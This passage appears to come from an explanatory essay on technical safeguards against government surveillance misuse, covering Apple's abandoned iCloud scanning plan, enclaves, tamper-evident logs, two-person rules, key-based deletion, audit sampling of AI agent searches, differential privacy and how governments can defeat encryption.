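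Apple planned in 2021 to use a related design to check photographs that people uploaded to iCloud against a list of known child abuse images. Apple would have learned nothing about an account's pictures until about 30 matched. To make the list harder to misuse, Apple said it would include only images supplied by child safety organisations in at least two countries. Critics still feared that governments would demand other lists, and Apple abandoned the plan in 2022.

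A question like "Who is planning violence?" is much harder to limit because a model has to interpret messages to answer it. An agency could run an approved model in an enclave and release only the names it flagged. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one kind of enclave, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. An inspector could confirm that the agency had used the approved model, but would need separate tests to find out whether the model also flagged peaceful protesters.

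### Catching misuse by staff

Once an agency has readable data, its own staff can misuse it. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported 12 cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. In several, employees looked up partners or former partners, and some cases were discovered only because the employee confessed.

A tamper-evident log makes an agency's searches of surveillance data harder to hide. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry would alter every later code. If the agency regularly sends the latest code to a court or inspector, it can't rewrite earlier entries without being caught. But the log can't show that an analyst's stated reason for a search was true, and it doesn't record searches of a copy of the data kept elsewhere.

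An agency can require two people to approve a search and enforce this by splitting the decryption key between them. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA announced a two-person rule for some of its system administrators. Such a rule protects against a rogue employee, but it makes it harder for one employee to reveal an unlawful programme.

Encryption keys can also enforce deletion. If an agency encrypts each day's records with a separate key and destroys the key after 30 days, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups. Destroying the key does not erase anything that someone decrypted and saved earlier. AI makes this problem worse because a model may already have turned the records into summaries and profiles, which need to be encrypted with the same key or given their own deletion date.

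Outside auditors can check whether these controls work, but AI agents would give them far more to check. If an agent made 10,000 searches for one investigation and an auditor spent a minute on each, the review would take about 167 hours. The auditor could instead check a random sample. If 1 per cent of the searches were improper, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one search was improper, the chance would be 3 per cent. Sampling is therefore good at finding routine abuse but would usually miss a single improper search, such as one for a former girlfriend.

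It would make more sense for two people to approve the agent's whole task, including its purpose, the data it may use and the people it may investigate. Software could then block anything outside those limits and record what the agent searched for and read. Auditors would also need to see how the searches fitted together, since an abuse can consist of steps that each look harmless.

An agency could also give the agent only differentially private statistics and limit the total privacy loss, ε. A thousand answers with an ε of 0.01 each could add up to an ε of 10. At that level, a set of answers could be up to about 22,000 times as likely with a person's data as without it, which guarantees very little privacy, so the agent would have to stop long before then. These statistics might suit research on crime trends, but they would be useless for finding a particular suspect.

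### Who can remove the protection

Most of these measures work only while a government, or a company that has to obey it, keeps using them.

| Measure | Who has to maintain it | How a government could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | App developers and users | Ban the apps, require access or scan phones |
| Confidential computing | AI company and chipmaker | Order a change to the software or enter the data centre |
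| Differential privacy | Whoever adds the noise | Use the original records, if it has them |
| Encrypted matching | Whoever holds the data and approves the list | Demand all the data |
| Logs, joint approval and deletion | The agency itself | Switch them off |

Encryption is harder to undo than a legal limit on surveillance because the methods are public and the software runs on people's own phones. A government that bans an encrypted app still has to stop people from using copies they already have, and it can't read their old messages just by changing the law.

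Governments can still pressure the companies most people rely on. China's counter-terrorism law requires internet companies to help with decryption, and India can order large messaging services to identify who first sent a message. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering new users in Britain its strongest encryption for cloud backups, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access.

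Companies also remove encryption for their own reasons. Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages in May 2026, within a week of announcing private AI chats on WhatsApp. It said very few people had turned it on. People can move to another app, but they have to persuade their friends to move too, so encryption protects far more people when it is the default.

Encryption can protect only data that people scramble before anyone else gets it, so it does not protect faces on street cameras, number plates or tax records.
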